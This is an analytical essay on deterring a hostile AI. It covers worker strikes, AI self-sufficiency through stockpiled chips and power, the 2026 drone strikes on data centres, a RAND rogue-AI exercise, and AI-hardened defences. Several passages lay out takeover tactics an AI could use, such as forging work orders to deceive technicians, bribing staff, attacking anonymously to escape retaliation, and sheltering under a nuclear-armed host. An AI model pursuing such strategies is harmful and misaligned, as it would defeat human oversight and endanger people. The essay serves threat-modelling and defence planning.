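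People who want to deter an AI face a trade-off between speed and credibility. A strike by grid workers would hurt the AI almost immediately, but it would also cut off hospitals and water pumps, so the AI might reasonably doubt that the strike would happen or last. A strike by chip engineers would be much easier for the public to tolerate, and so more believable, but for years it might only slow the AI's growth. If the AI's stock of chips had been doubling every year, a one-year strike would leave it with half the chips it had expected.

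Strikes also have to involve nearly all workers to halt production. When several thousand Samsung workers went on strike in July 2024, the company reported no disruption to production. Managers and the remaining staff can keep a highly automated plant running for a while.

### Why reserves matter more than self-sufficiency

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that killing everybody before robots had replaced all the human workers an AI depends on would be suicide for the AI.

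An AI could attack before it was self-sufficient if its reserves would last until it could build replacements. AI Impacts estimates that an AI processor lasts about five to seven years, which would give the AI several years to learn to make new ones. It would have to secure a power supply much sooner, within days. It might start with one data centre, one power station and enough robots to maintain both, and expand from there.

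If chip production stopped, a stock that had been growing rapidly would last longer because most of its chips would be new. If every chip lasts exactly six years and the world had been making the same number each year, half the stock would be left after three years and a sixth after five. If the stock had been doubling every year, about 89% would be left after three years and about half after five.

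Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that the AI could also run more copies of itself on the same hardware by compressing itself into smaller models or making its code more efficient. If it halved the computing power each copy needed every year, then after five years the surviving half of the chips could run 16 times as many copies as all the chips did at the start. Cotra expects these software gains to run out eventually, but they would only have to last until the AI could make chips.

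Power supplies would also last longer if other users disappeared. According to the IMF (2025), AI accounts for less than a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity demand this decade. Data centres of all kinds use under 2% of the world's electricity. Even in Ireland, which has the highest share among advanced economies, they use little more than a fifth. Without other users, the same stock of fuel could therefore last Ireland's data centres almost five times as long.

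In practice, it would be harder for the AI to use the power that people no longer needed. Fridges, heaters and street lights would keep running after their owners died, so the AI would have to disconnect them. If it disconnected too many at once, generators across the grid could shut down automatically to prevent damage. The spare power would also often be in the wrong place. For example, a hydroelectric dam in Quebec couldn't supply a data centre in Virginia if the line between them was down.

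An AI could solve many of these problems in advance. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggests imagining how someone like the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could help an AI keep running without people, since people might soon give an AI that much influence. The finance chief could approve a data centre with its own solar farm and batteries, keep a generous stock of spare parts and buy a fleet of maintenance robots, and could give respectable business reasons for all of these.

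### How good is the reserves argument?

AI Impacts points out that the AI would be betting its future on skills it had never used. It might be fairly sure that it could rebuild a chip plant from manuals, but if it was wrong, it couldn't ask anybody for help. It could practise first, but people could spot an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals.

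This objection is strongest against an AI that starts with no experience, and weaker if companies provide that experience themselves. If SK hynix succeeds in building a plant where AI makes the operating decisions, an AI could learn to run chip production openly, with the company paying for it. Repairs would be harder to practise because robots would have to do them.

The chips' lifespan of five to seven years may partly reflect how soon owners want something faster. An AI that ran its chips cool and kept spares in storage might make them last much longer, and some people think decades. The AI might also settle for worse chips. For example, it could draw circuits with a beam of electrons, which is far too slow for commercial mass production but uses much simpler machines than ASML's. An AI with no competitors and plenty of empty land could build a great many of these machines.

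Reserves don't help an AI that lacks robots able to do repairs. Spare transformers are useless if nothing can lift them into place, and today's robots are too few and too clumsy to keep even a small part of this infrastructure running. Reserves therefore mean that AI could do without people sooner, perhaps by several years, but it can't do so today.

The argument also applies better to extinction than to a strike. People on strike would still be using electricity, so the AI would have no spare power unless it took theirs. They could also interfere with its attempts to build replacements. But strikers who shut down the grid would run short of clean water within days, while an AI with its own solar farm might be able to wait for years.

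### Could anyone restart the chip plants?

Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault, and much of this is tacit knowledge, learned on the job and never written down. AI Impacts similarly points out that engineers often pass on their skills through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found these skills difficult to copy.

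TSMC's own figures only partly support Lee. Its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, which gives some idea of how much there is to know. But somebody has described each registered secret, so an AI with access to the register could read it. TSMC is also turning its employees' experience into standard software procedures. The knowledge that remains tacit is hard to measure, because the people who have it may not realise that it needs explaining.

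The company manages to teach newcomers. People hired in 2025 make up about a tenth of its workforce, and employees averaged 90 hours of training that year. But in Lee's thought experiment, the people who would teach newcomers are gone too.

The first of Cotra's two replies is that companies will already have trained AI to do this work, because automating what a Taiwanese engineer does would be very profitable. The AI would have learned by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and gets rewarded for good results, so nobody would need to put the knowledge into words. Lee doubts that the profits would be so large, since replacing the staff would save their wages but might not make the plant run much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from opening new plants to meet the demand for AI chips, especially in countries without enough trained people.

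Her second reply is that AI may become so good at learning that it doesn't need the old knowledge. If it met an unfamiliar machine, it would search the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The second reply is good if the AI has enough time. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so an AI that had to see finished chips before trying again would get only about 20 rounds in five years. It could learn much faster by testing many variations in each round and measuring wafers partway through, but each failure would use up materials and wear out machines that it couldn't yet replace. The AI's stock of chips would easily last through three years of relearning, but would probably run out if relearning took Lee's "decades".

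If Cotra is right that AI will learn the work from human engineers, people could keep their leverage for longer by keeping AI out of some plants, or at least out of some jobs. This would gain them little if the other reply is right and AI can work everything out for itself.

### AI-directed workers

Skilled workers have leverage when they strike because few other people can do their jobs. AI could remove that leverage by using a camera and an earpiece to guide unskilled replacements through the work, for example by telling them which valve to turn.

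Suppose a plant needs 1,000 workers and 3,000 people have the right skills. A strike succeeds if more than two thirds of them refuse to work. If AI could instead guide anyone through the job, and 300,000 people lived close enough to do it, the strike would succeed only if more than 99.6% of them refused. The plant could very probably hire 1,000 of them by offering ten times the usual wage.

TSMC already uses smart wearable devices on a small scale to help teams in different places work together. If an expert in Taiwan can guide a colleague through physical work in Arizona, an AI with the same knowledge could do so for a stranger.

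A newcomer following an AI's instructions through an earpiece could probably replace a server on the first day. But joining a high-voltage cable takes practice as well as knowledge, and a mistake can be fatal. Some work also needs people to notice things that a camera misses, such as an odd smell or a vibration. AI guidance should therefore weaken strikes by data centre staff sooner than strikes by line workers.

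Cotra goes much further and asks whether a thousand unskilled people could keep an AI population going if millions of robots did most of the physical work and people did the rest. Lee thinks that's far too few people, because jobs such as felling trees and replacing fibre-optic cables on telephone poles are so spread out. Instructions through an earpiece can replace a worker's training, but workers still have to travel between jobs.

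### Coercion, payment and deception

An AI could force people to work, but it would need to feed them and control the places where they live, so it would also depend on farmers and guards. Skilled captives could also resist without openly refusing. In a chip plant, a slightly wrong setting might ruin a month's output and look like an honest mistake. Such sabotage is harder when an AI uses a camera to guide workers through their tasks, because it can also use the camera to monitor them.

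Paying people is simpler than forcing them to work, and it would need no violence as long as money kept its value. AI Impacts argues that persuading or enslaving everybody with the relevant skills would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the skilled people are scattered around the world and have different loyalties. That is true while AI needs all of them, but if it needed only one working power station and one data centre, it could choose the sites where people were easiest to bribe.

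Deception may be the most serious of the three, because it requires the least change. Cotra notes that an AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret. A technician who replaces a cooling pump today follows a work order and has no particular reason to ask who wrote it. If a hostile AI sent the order in a real company's name, the technician would do the same work for the same pay, and couldn't go on strike against the AI without knowing that it was the employer.

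## Attacks, outages and crisis exercises as evidence of what people can disable

An AI might deceive, bribe or replace the workers it depends on, but that would not protect its data centres from a drone attack. The damage people could do today is the baseline for judging whether threats of destruction are weakening. Estimates of that damage were mostly theoretical until 2026, when armies attacked large commercial data centres in two wars.

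### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's leading cloud computing company. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, this may have been the first time anyone targeted data centres in a war. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. The US military runs an unclassified version of the AI model Claude on AWS, but it hasn't disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

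Cloud companies expect to lose a data centre occasionally. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. But the drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the usual recovery plans.

Repairs have been very slow. At the end of April, neither region could run customers' applications (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). In September, AWS gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Most customers were working again by then, because they had restored backups in other regions or copied whatever data they could still reach.

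In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in four days. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex has only five in Russia. After the first strike, on 8 October, the company shut the site and moved its work elsewhere, while connections to its network fell to about 70% of normal. Yandex warned customers that they might not be able to start anything new on its cloud. On 9 October drones hit a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, the country's largest according to *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* (Tom's Hardware), and on 11 October they hit a site in the Vladimir region.

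Yandex eventually restored 97.16% of its customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the rest was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. New equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

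What happened to Yandex's AI hardware is less clear. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that fire and smoke had probably badly damaged all three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train language models, and that replacing their chips could take years. Eleven days later, Yandex said that the supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). They were still out of service, so they had probably been idle for at least two weeks. Yandex has a commercial reason to play down the damage.

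Russia had been doing the same to Ukraine. Antoniuk reports that Russian strikes in late September damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres and forced some facilities to shut down completely. One attack cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

### What an AI would lose in such an attack

These attacks put computing capacity out of use for much longer than they interrupted the work that depended on it. Businesses that had backups and somewhere to run them recovered while the buildings were still in ruins. A hostile AI with backups could do the same, so a strike on a data centre is more likely to reduce the AI's computing capacity than to destroy the AI.

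Moving work also requires spare capacity. Suppose a company has five equal data centres, each running at 60% of capacity. It can lose two without losing any work, because the other three can carry the whole load by running at full capacity. If it loses one more, it can no longer do a third of its work. Owners of AI chips usually try to keep them busy all the time because the chips are expensive, so an AI would probably have less spare capacity than this and would lose useful work from the first strike.

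The repair times are the most encouraging part of this evidence for anyone who wants to deter an AI. Amazon plans to invest $220 billion this year, mostly in new infrastructure, and it has staff, suppliers and help from local authorities. It still couldn't reopen its damaged sites within six months. An AI at war with people would face the same damage and have nobody to repair it until it had capable robots.

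These cases are much weaker evidence that people would be willing to attack an AI, because Iran, Ukraine and Russia were already at war and hitting an enemy's infrastructure, not their own.

The attacks may already have changed some investors' plans. The United Arab Emirates is planning a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as its first tenant. OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease in September, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by MSN. A deal this large could have stalled for many reasons, but if the drones are the reason, a threat to data centres can influence where people put their chips. An AI planning its own expansion would face the same decision.

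The victims have also started to adapt. Yandex has opened availability zones in secret locations and now makes backups by default, according to *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* (Tom's Hardware). Ukraine is moving equipment underground and abroad. An AI could learn from these attacks without being attacked itself.

### Cable cuts and power failures

Accidents are also evidence of how much disruption AI infrastructure can absorb. In September 2025, damage to several undersea cables in the Red Sea slowed internet traffic between Europe and Asia. Microsoft rerouted traffic, and its Azure cloud customers mostly experienced delays rather than an outage. Cutting a few cables would therefore inconvenience an AI but do it little harm.

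A power failure on 28 April 2025 cut electricity to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal in the middle of the day, and most customers had it back by the next morning. Data centres there largely kept running on batteries and diesel generators. To shut down an AI by cutting its power, people would have to keep the power off until the diesel ran out and stop anyone from delivering more.

Accidents probably understate how much people could disable on purpose. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, grid engineers were trying to restore the supply as fast as they could, and nobody was trying to stop them. However, an accidental blackout requires no decision, while a government that blacked out a country deliberately would have to keep choosing to do so as its citizens begged it to stop.

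### Vermeer's three ways to fight an AI worldwide

Vermeer considers how to respond to an AI that has spread around the world or is about to, can keep running without human maintainers, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. This is a much harder problem than disabling a few data centres. He examines three responses that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

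The most destructive option is to set off nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. He thinks this would make sense only if the pulse damaged enough equipment, enough weapons were available, the attack set the AI back more than it set people back, and no other nuclear power retaliated. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would be met, especially for a worldwide attack.

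Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength about tenfold. Large data centres may be well shielded simply because of how they are built. Power lines are more exposed, so the pulse might wreck the grid that people rely on while leaving many of the AI's computers intact.

Nobody can find out how well a pulse would work without setting one off. That uncertainty makes a pulse a bad weapon to rely on, but it matters less for deterrence, because the AI can't be sure of surviving. The harm to people undermines the threat more seriously, because the AI can predict that harm much better than the damage to its own chips.

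Vermeer next considers shutting down the internet, through technical measures or physical disconnection, so that the AI could no longer spread or coordinate its copies. The technical measures might stop most ordinary traffic for a while, but they would require control over many organisations at the same time, some of them abroad. They would also interfere with systems designed mainly for human convenience, which a capable AI might not need.

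He thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to matter. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and satellite and private links. Partial disconnection could slow the AI down, but it would also disrupt services such as finance and traffic control and deprive the people hunting for the AI of internet access.

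The last option is to send specialised AI against the rogue AI. What Vermeer calls digital vermin would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, and they would do less damage to the infrastructure people need. But they are highly speculative and could themselves get out of control.

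If people restrict hunter/killer AI tightly, it may lose to a rogue AI that has no such restrictions, but giving it enough freedom to win may create a second rogue AI. Its owners could give it entire data centres to run on, which might be an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power wherever it could. That advantage would disappear if the rogue AI already controlled the data centres.

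Vermeer suggests that people could combine these options, with a pulse as the last resort, but he doubts that even a combination would be enough. He concludes that governments should plan with their partners before a crisis, and that the lack of good tools makes prevention more important.

He left out missile strikes on power and computing facilities because they would be hard to scale up to the whole world, and cutting the power to particular data centres because that is a local measure. He thinks local measures like these would probably be better than a pulse where people can identify specific targets. These measures also matter most for deterrence today, because the most capable AI systems need large data centres, which are hard to hide.

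### How much people could disable today

The table gives rough judgements based on these cases and Vermeer's analysis. They apply only if people act before the AI has interfered with their weapons, switches or communications.

| Target | How much people could disable | For how long | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large data centre in a known place | Nearly all of it | Six months or more after a successful strike | Air defences, or a host country that objects |
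| Most large data centres in one country | Most of them, if the government is determined | As long as the power stays off, or months after strikes | Loss of services that people need |
| Production of leading AI chips | Nearly all of it | Probably years | Severe economic damage, and little immediate effect on the AI |
| The world's internet | Part of it | Uncertain | Too many routes, and great harm to people |
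| Every copy of an AI that has spread widely | Not reliably | Not applicable | People can't find all the copies |

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. If both governments were determined to disable most of it, they could probably do so within days. If only one government tried, an AI with copies in both countries could keep running in the other.

The attacks of 2026 were tiny on this scale. The Kaluga campus, at 63 megawatts, uses very roughly a thousandth of the electricity used by the world's data centres. The planned complex in Abu Dhabi would be about 80 times as large. As companies put more of their chips into giant campuses, people need to hit fewer places to do the same damage, so this trend may be making the threat stronger for now. An AI worried about retaliation would prefer many small sites, even if they were less efficient.

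### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Being able to destroy a data centre is not much use to a government that doesn't know whom to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how American officials and experts might respond to a rogue AI. The exercise ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time.

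Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior US government officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Each group played the most senior members of the National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor, and had two hours to decide what to recommend to the president.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.

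All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because almost everything else depended on the answer. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want China in a coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

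Uncertainty therefore blocked the most decisive responses. But participants identified several others that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

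Every group now wanted to strike back, but none was sure how. Participants' suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of robots and vehicles, or even knew which ones were in use. They had no detailed list of what infrastructure to disconnect first. Many thought that once the AI had spread so far, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

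### Willingness and capability

On this evidence, the participants lacked preparation more than resolve. They already believed a rogue AI was worth fighting, but they didn't have what they needed to respond with their weapons and switches, including a plan, secure communications, arrangements with the companies that own the machines, and a way to reach the Chinese government. Under the four-part test, the threat failed mainly because people couldn't act after the AI had moved first.

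However, a real president might hesitate much longer than the game's participants, who did not have to black out a real city or explain the deaths to the public. Participants did worry about the economic and social effects of emergency measures, and asked for better estimates of them. They also disagreed about whether to encourage ordinary people to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment that the country needed to recover.

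The exercise suggests that an AI could weaken deterrence without protecting any buildings, by attacking anonymously. In the earlier example, the AI expected to lose 80 from retaliation and was deterred because it would gain only 40 by seizing what it wanted. If it also thought that people had a 40% chance of identifying it, its expected loss would fall to 32 and it would attack. If it could make the attack look Chinese, the United States might retaliate against China instead.

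Anonymity may not last, though. An AI that takes over factories has to reveal itself at some point, and people can investigate before punishing it. But the agents in the scenario used their week to spread, so people had much less chance of punishing them by the time it was clear who was responsible.

During the crisis, participants asked for ways to deter hostile states that might take advantage of America's distraction. Smith and colleagues don't list deterring the AI among the capabilities that participants wanted. This makes sense in a scenario where the AI has already attacked and nobody knows its goals, but it also means that the exercise can't show whether a clear warning beforehand would have made a difference. RAND could learn more by adding an earlier turn in which participants suspect an AI and have to decide what to threaten.

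Many of the gaps would be fairly cheap to close. A government can list the facilities to disconnect, install manual switches and rehearse using them without inventing a new weapon.

### Sabotage as a deterrent between states

The idea that people can reliably sabotage AI projects is central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage is relatively easy, with options ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that the threat of it already restrains any state tempted to bid for dominance. The later attacks on AWS and Yandex support the claim about physical strikes, since fairly simple drones put large sites out of action for months. They are not evidence about covert sabotage, which is harder to judge because successful cases may stay secret.

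Critics mostly accept that data centres are vulnerable but doubt other steps in the argument. MIRI questions whether a state could tell in time that a rival was close to the decisive breakthrough, and would prefer an earlier red line that leaves more time to respond. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that the threatening state must also expect to lose badly if its rival succeeds, and be willing to risk a war to prevent that. The rival must then back down rather than retaliate.

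Later in 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to their critics that deterrence is the best option available, though not a perfect one, and that a threat can work even when the red line is somewhat vague, as Cold War threats often were.

Of the methods that work against a rival state, attacking the buildings is the most likely to work against a hostile AI, because a drone does the same damage whoever is using the computers. Covert sabotage would work less well. A state might slow down a rival's project by tampering with its software for months before anyone noticed, but an AI that writes and checks the software itself would be much more likely to spot the tampering. It might also be better at cyberattacks than the people trying to sabotage it.

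Delaying a hostile AI is also worth less than delaying a rival state's project. A state that sets a rival's project back by a year can attack again if it needs to, but a hostile AI that is already running can use that year to spread or strike back, unless the attack also takes away most of its computing power. This makes MIRI's concern about timing even more serious here. People would want to set the red line at an early sign of hostility, such as an AI secretly copying itself to outside servers, rather than at an attempt to seize power.

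Attacking an AI could still start a war, because its data centres are on some country's territory. If the host government agrees that the AI is dangerous, it can cut the power itself without anyone sending missiles. If it doesn't agree, perhaps because the AI has deceived it or made it rich, bombing the data centre means attacking that country. An AI could therefore protect itself by finding a nuclear-armed country to host it. The main governments could counter this by agreeing beforehand that each would shut down a hostile AI on its own territory or let others do so.

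Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of vague red lines is the hardest to transfer to AI systems. Vagueness worked in the Cold War partly because each side feared what the other might do, and partly because they could talk when they misjudged each other. An AI may be less cautious than a government, and people may not know there is an AI to talk to until it has acted. But an AI could read everything people publish about their plans, so people could tell it exactly what they would do, and under what circumstances, before they knew it was hostile.

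## Engineering studies of AI-designed defences

The companies whose data centres came under drone attack in 2026 had planned for fires and power cuts but not for war. An AI that expected people to retaliate would plan for it. Most of the evidence on how well such planning might work comes from related subjects, chiefly the use of AI to secure ordinary software and the debate over whether AI could protect one nuclear-armed state from another.

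### Proving that software is secure

Some retaliation, such as covert sabotage and the hunter/killer programs that Vermeer considered, depends on breaking into the AI's computers. Attackers often get in through a bug, so an AI with bug-free software would be much harder to attack this way.

Programmers usually look for bugs by testing, which tries only some of the inputs a program might receive. Formal verification can cover every input. It requires an exact statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A small program checks the proof and rejects it if any step is wrong. Until recently, writing such proofs took experts years.

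Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Google already tests these libraries by fuzzing, or running them on many unusual inputs to see whether they crash. The researchers turned these tests into specifications. Claude then proved that the compiled programs would finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

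The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, more than any human team would write. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them.

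The guarantee has large gaps. It covers only the parts of each library that the tests exercise, and it assumes that each program runs in a single thread on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most data centres use other kinds of processor and run many threads at once. The proofs rule out crashes but not all other mistakes. For example, a login page that accepts any password beginning with the letter A can let an intruder in without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs like this rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

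Other teams are closing some of the gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, describes a proof covering a complete Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor, a type far more common than RISC-V. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaProof Code* that the code library behind the messaging app Signal has several of the security properties its designers intended. One of them, forward secrecy, means that somebody who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages, which is much closer to what a defender cares about than the absence of crashes.

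The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to take on trust, because those lines define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing such definitions is now the bottleneck, since a proof shows only that a program matches its own model and specification. Their firm sells verification services, but they are right. A specification for a power station might require that only an authorised operator can open a breaker, but omit the rule that resetting a password by email doesn't make somebody an authorised operator.

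An AI could use verified software to keep people out of its data centres, and people could use it to keep an AI out of the breakers, warning systems and communications they would need to retaliate. People could let an AI they distrust write the proofs, because the checker would reject a false one, but they would still have to write the specification themselves or at least read it closely. A team could read a 26,000-line specification in a few weeks, but not the 6.5 million lines of proof that Chaudhuri and colleagues generated.

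Verification doesn't stop physical force, because a proof that a program never crashes holds only while the computer has power. It also does little against a bribed technician or a stolen password. If AI keeps improving as it did in autumn 2026, it could make sabotage through software much harder within a few years, but air strikes and blackouts would be as effective as before.

### Rushed patches

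Nobody has verified most of the software now in use, so defenders still have to find bugs and patch them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report for the Associated Press, describe companies causing other glitches as they race to patch the flaws that AI tools uncover. On 17 November, a classified network at the US National Security Agency went offline, which the agency said happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems hadn't come back up after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

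The link to AI is weaker for the other outages that month. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI had not caused the outage. The government found no sign that the outages were connected.

Patching has sped up, though. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. Emergency patches are often installed within hours, without full testing, and they change components that the rest of the system depends on. Delaying a patch is also dangerous. Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention a Google report that hackers are using AI to identify the flaw a patch fixes so that they can exploit it.

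Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Reuters that AI is more valuable to defenders. Both could be right at different times. Attackers benefit while many old bugs remain. Once defenders have fixed most of them, attackers have less to find, unless new code adds bugs as quickly as defenders fix them.

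An AI securing its own data centres would have some advantages over a bank. It could try every patch on a copy of the system first, and it might not have to work around software from the 1990s. People would be retaliating through old grid controls and military networks, which are the most likely to break when patched in a hurry. For the next few years, rushed patching may therefore weaken people's ability to retaliate more than it weakens an AI's defences.

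### What it costs to stop a missile

To survive an air strike, an AI would have to shoot down the missiles, put its machines out of reach, or have enough spare machines to keep running. Whether it could afford to shoot down the missiles depends partly on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The defender has to spend $10 for every $1 the attacker spends, so the attacker can win by building more missiles. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend 10 cents for every $1 the attacker spends.

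This assumes that every interceptor hits. Pimpale's longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the accuracy of each of the United States' 44 existing interceptors at 55%. If their misses are independent, a defender needs six of them for a 99% chance of stopping one warhead. Decoys increase the number needed. The table shows how much the defender spends for each dollar the attacker spends if the missile costs $1 million. In the last column, the missile releases one warhead and nine decoys, which cost almost nothing and which the defender can't tell from the warhead.

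| Price of an interceptor | Every interceptor hits | 55% accuracy | 55% accuracy and nine decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $60 | $600 |
| $1 million | $1 | $6 | $60 |
| $100,000 | $0.10 | $0.60 | $6 |

If the attacker uses decoys, it still has the advantage even after interceptors become 100 times cheaper. AI might also make interceptors more accurate and better at recognising decoys, so the actual cost ratio could be much better for the defender. But other things besides the price of interceptors also have to change.

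A defender can still win with a bad cost ratio. If an AI's robot factories had made it ten times richer than the people attacking it, it could afford to spend $10 for every $1 they spent. It might also be sensible to spend $60 million stopping a $1 million missile that would otherwise destroy a data centre worth billions.

Data centres are easier to defend than countries. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that protecting small areas from small rockets, as Israel's Iron Dome does, is vastly easier than protecting the whole continental United States from Russian or Chinese missiles. An AI with a dozen large campuses would have a relatively small area to protect, but it would also have to protect the power lines. If the attackers used cheap drones, even a $100,000 interceptor might cost more than its target.

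### Could AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, without any progress in robotics. According to Pimpale, aerospace companies spend most of their money on office work, most of which AI could do. Engineers design and analyse, while lawyers and accountants handle contracts and compliance. Military products should benefit even more than commercial ones, because they involve more paperwork and because workers with security clearances are scarce and expensive.

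Components could get cheaper for the same reason. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, because the manufacturer has to recover those costs from a small number of sales.

Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22% on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51% is the direct cost of what they sell, which includes welding, assembly, materials, purchased parts and some engineering.

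These figures alone don't imply a tenfold cut in costs. If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still have to pay the remaining 31 to 51%, so their costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. To reach ten, they would also have to cut that remainder by between two thirds and four fifths. Cheaper components and automated quality control might achieve some of this, but workers would still have to weld the tanks. Research also has physical costs, including propellant, test sites and hardware that engineers destroy in tests.

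Launch companies that are still developing new rockets probably also spend an unusually large share of their money on research. A factory that makes 100,000 identical interceptors has such a low design cost per interceptor that free design work would save it little. The price of star trackers would fall a lot if buyers ordered enough of them, with or without AI.

Even a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's, whereas in Pimpale's example the interceptor becomes 100 times cheaper. The longer article suggests that costs could fall by "orders of magnitude", but the accounts of the two launch companies support that even less.

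The example also holds the price of missiles fixed. That is reasonable if only one side has advanced AI, which is the situation Pimpale has in mind. But if people still have AI systems they can trust, those systems could make missiles cheaper too, and the ratio might hardly change. An AI opponent would be in the strongest position if it could prevent this, perhaps because the only good AI available to the arms makers was a copy of itself.

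### Bunkers and hidden sites

Burying a data centre might be cheaper than defending it with interceptors. Winter-Levy says that some military command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. But a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and turns nearly all of it into heat. Its power lines and cooling equipment would have to reach the surface, where people could attack them.

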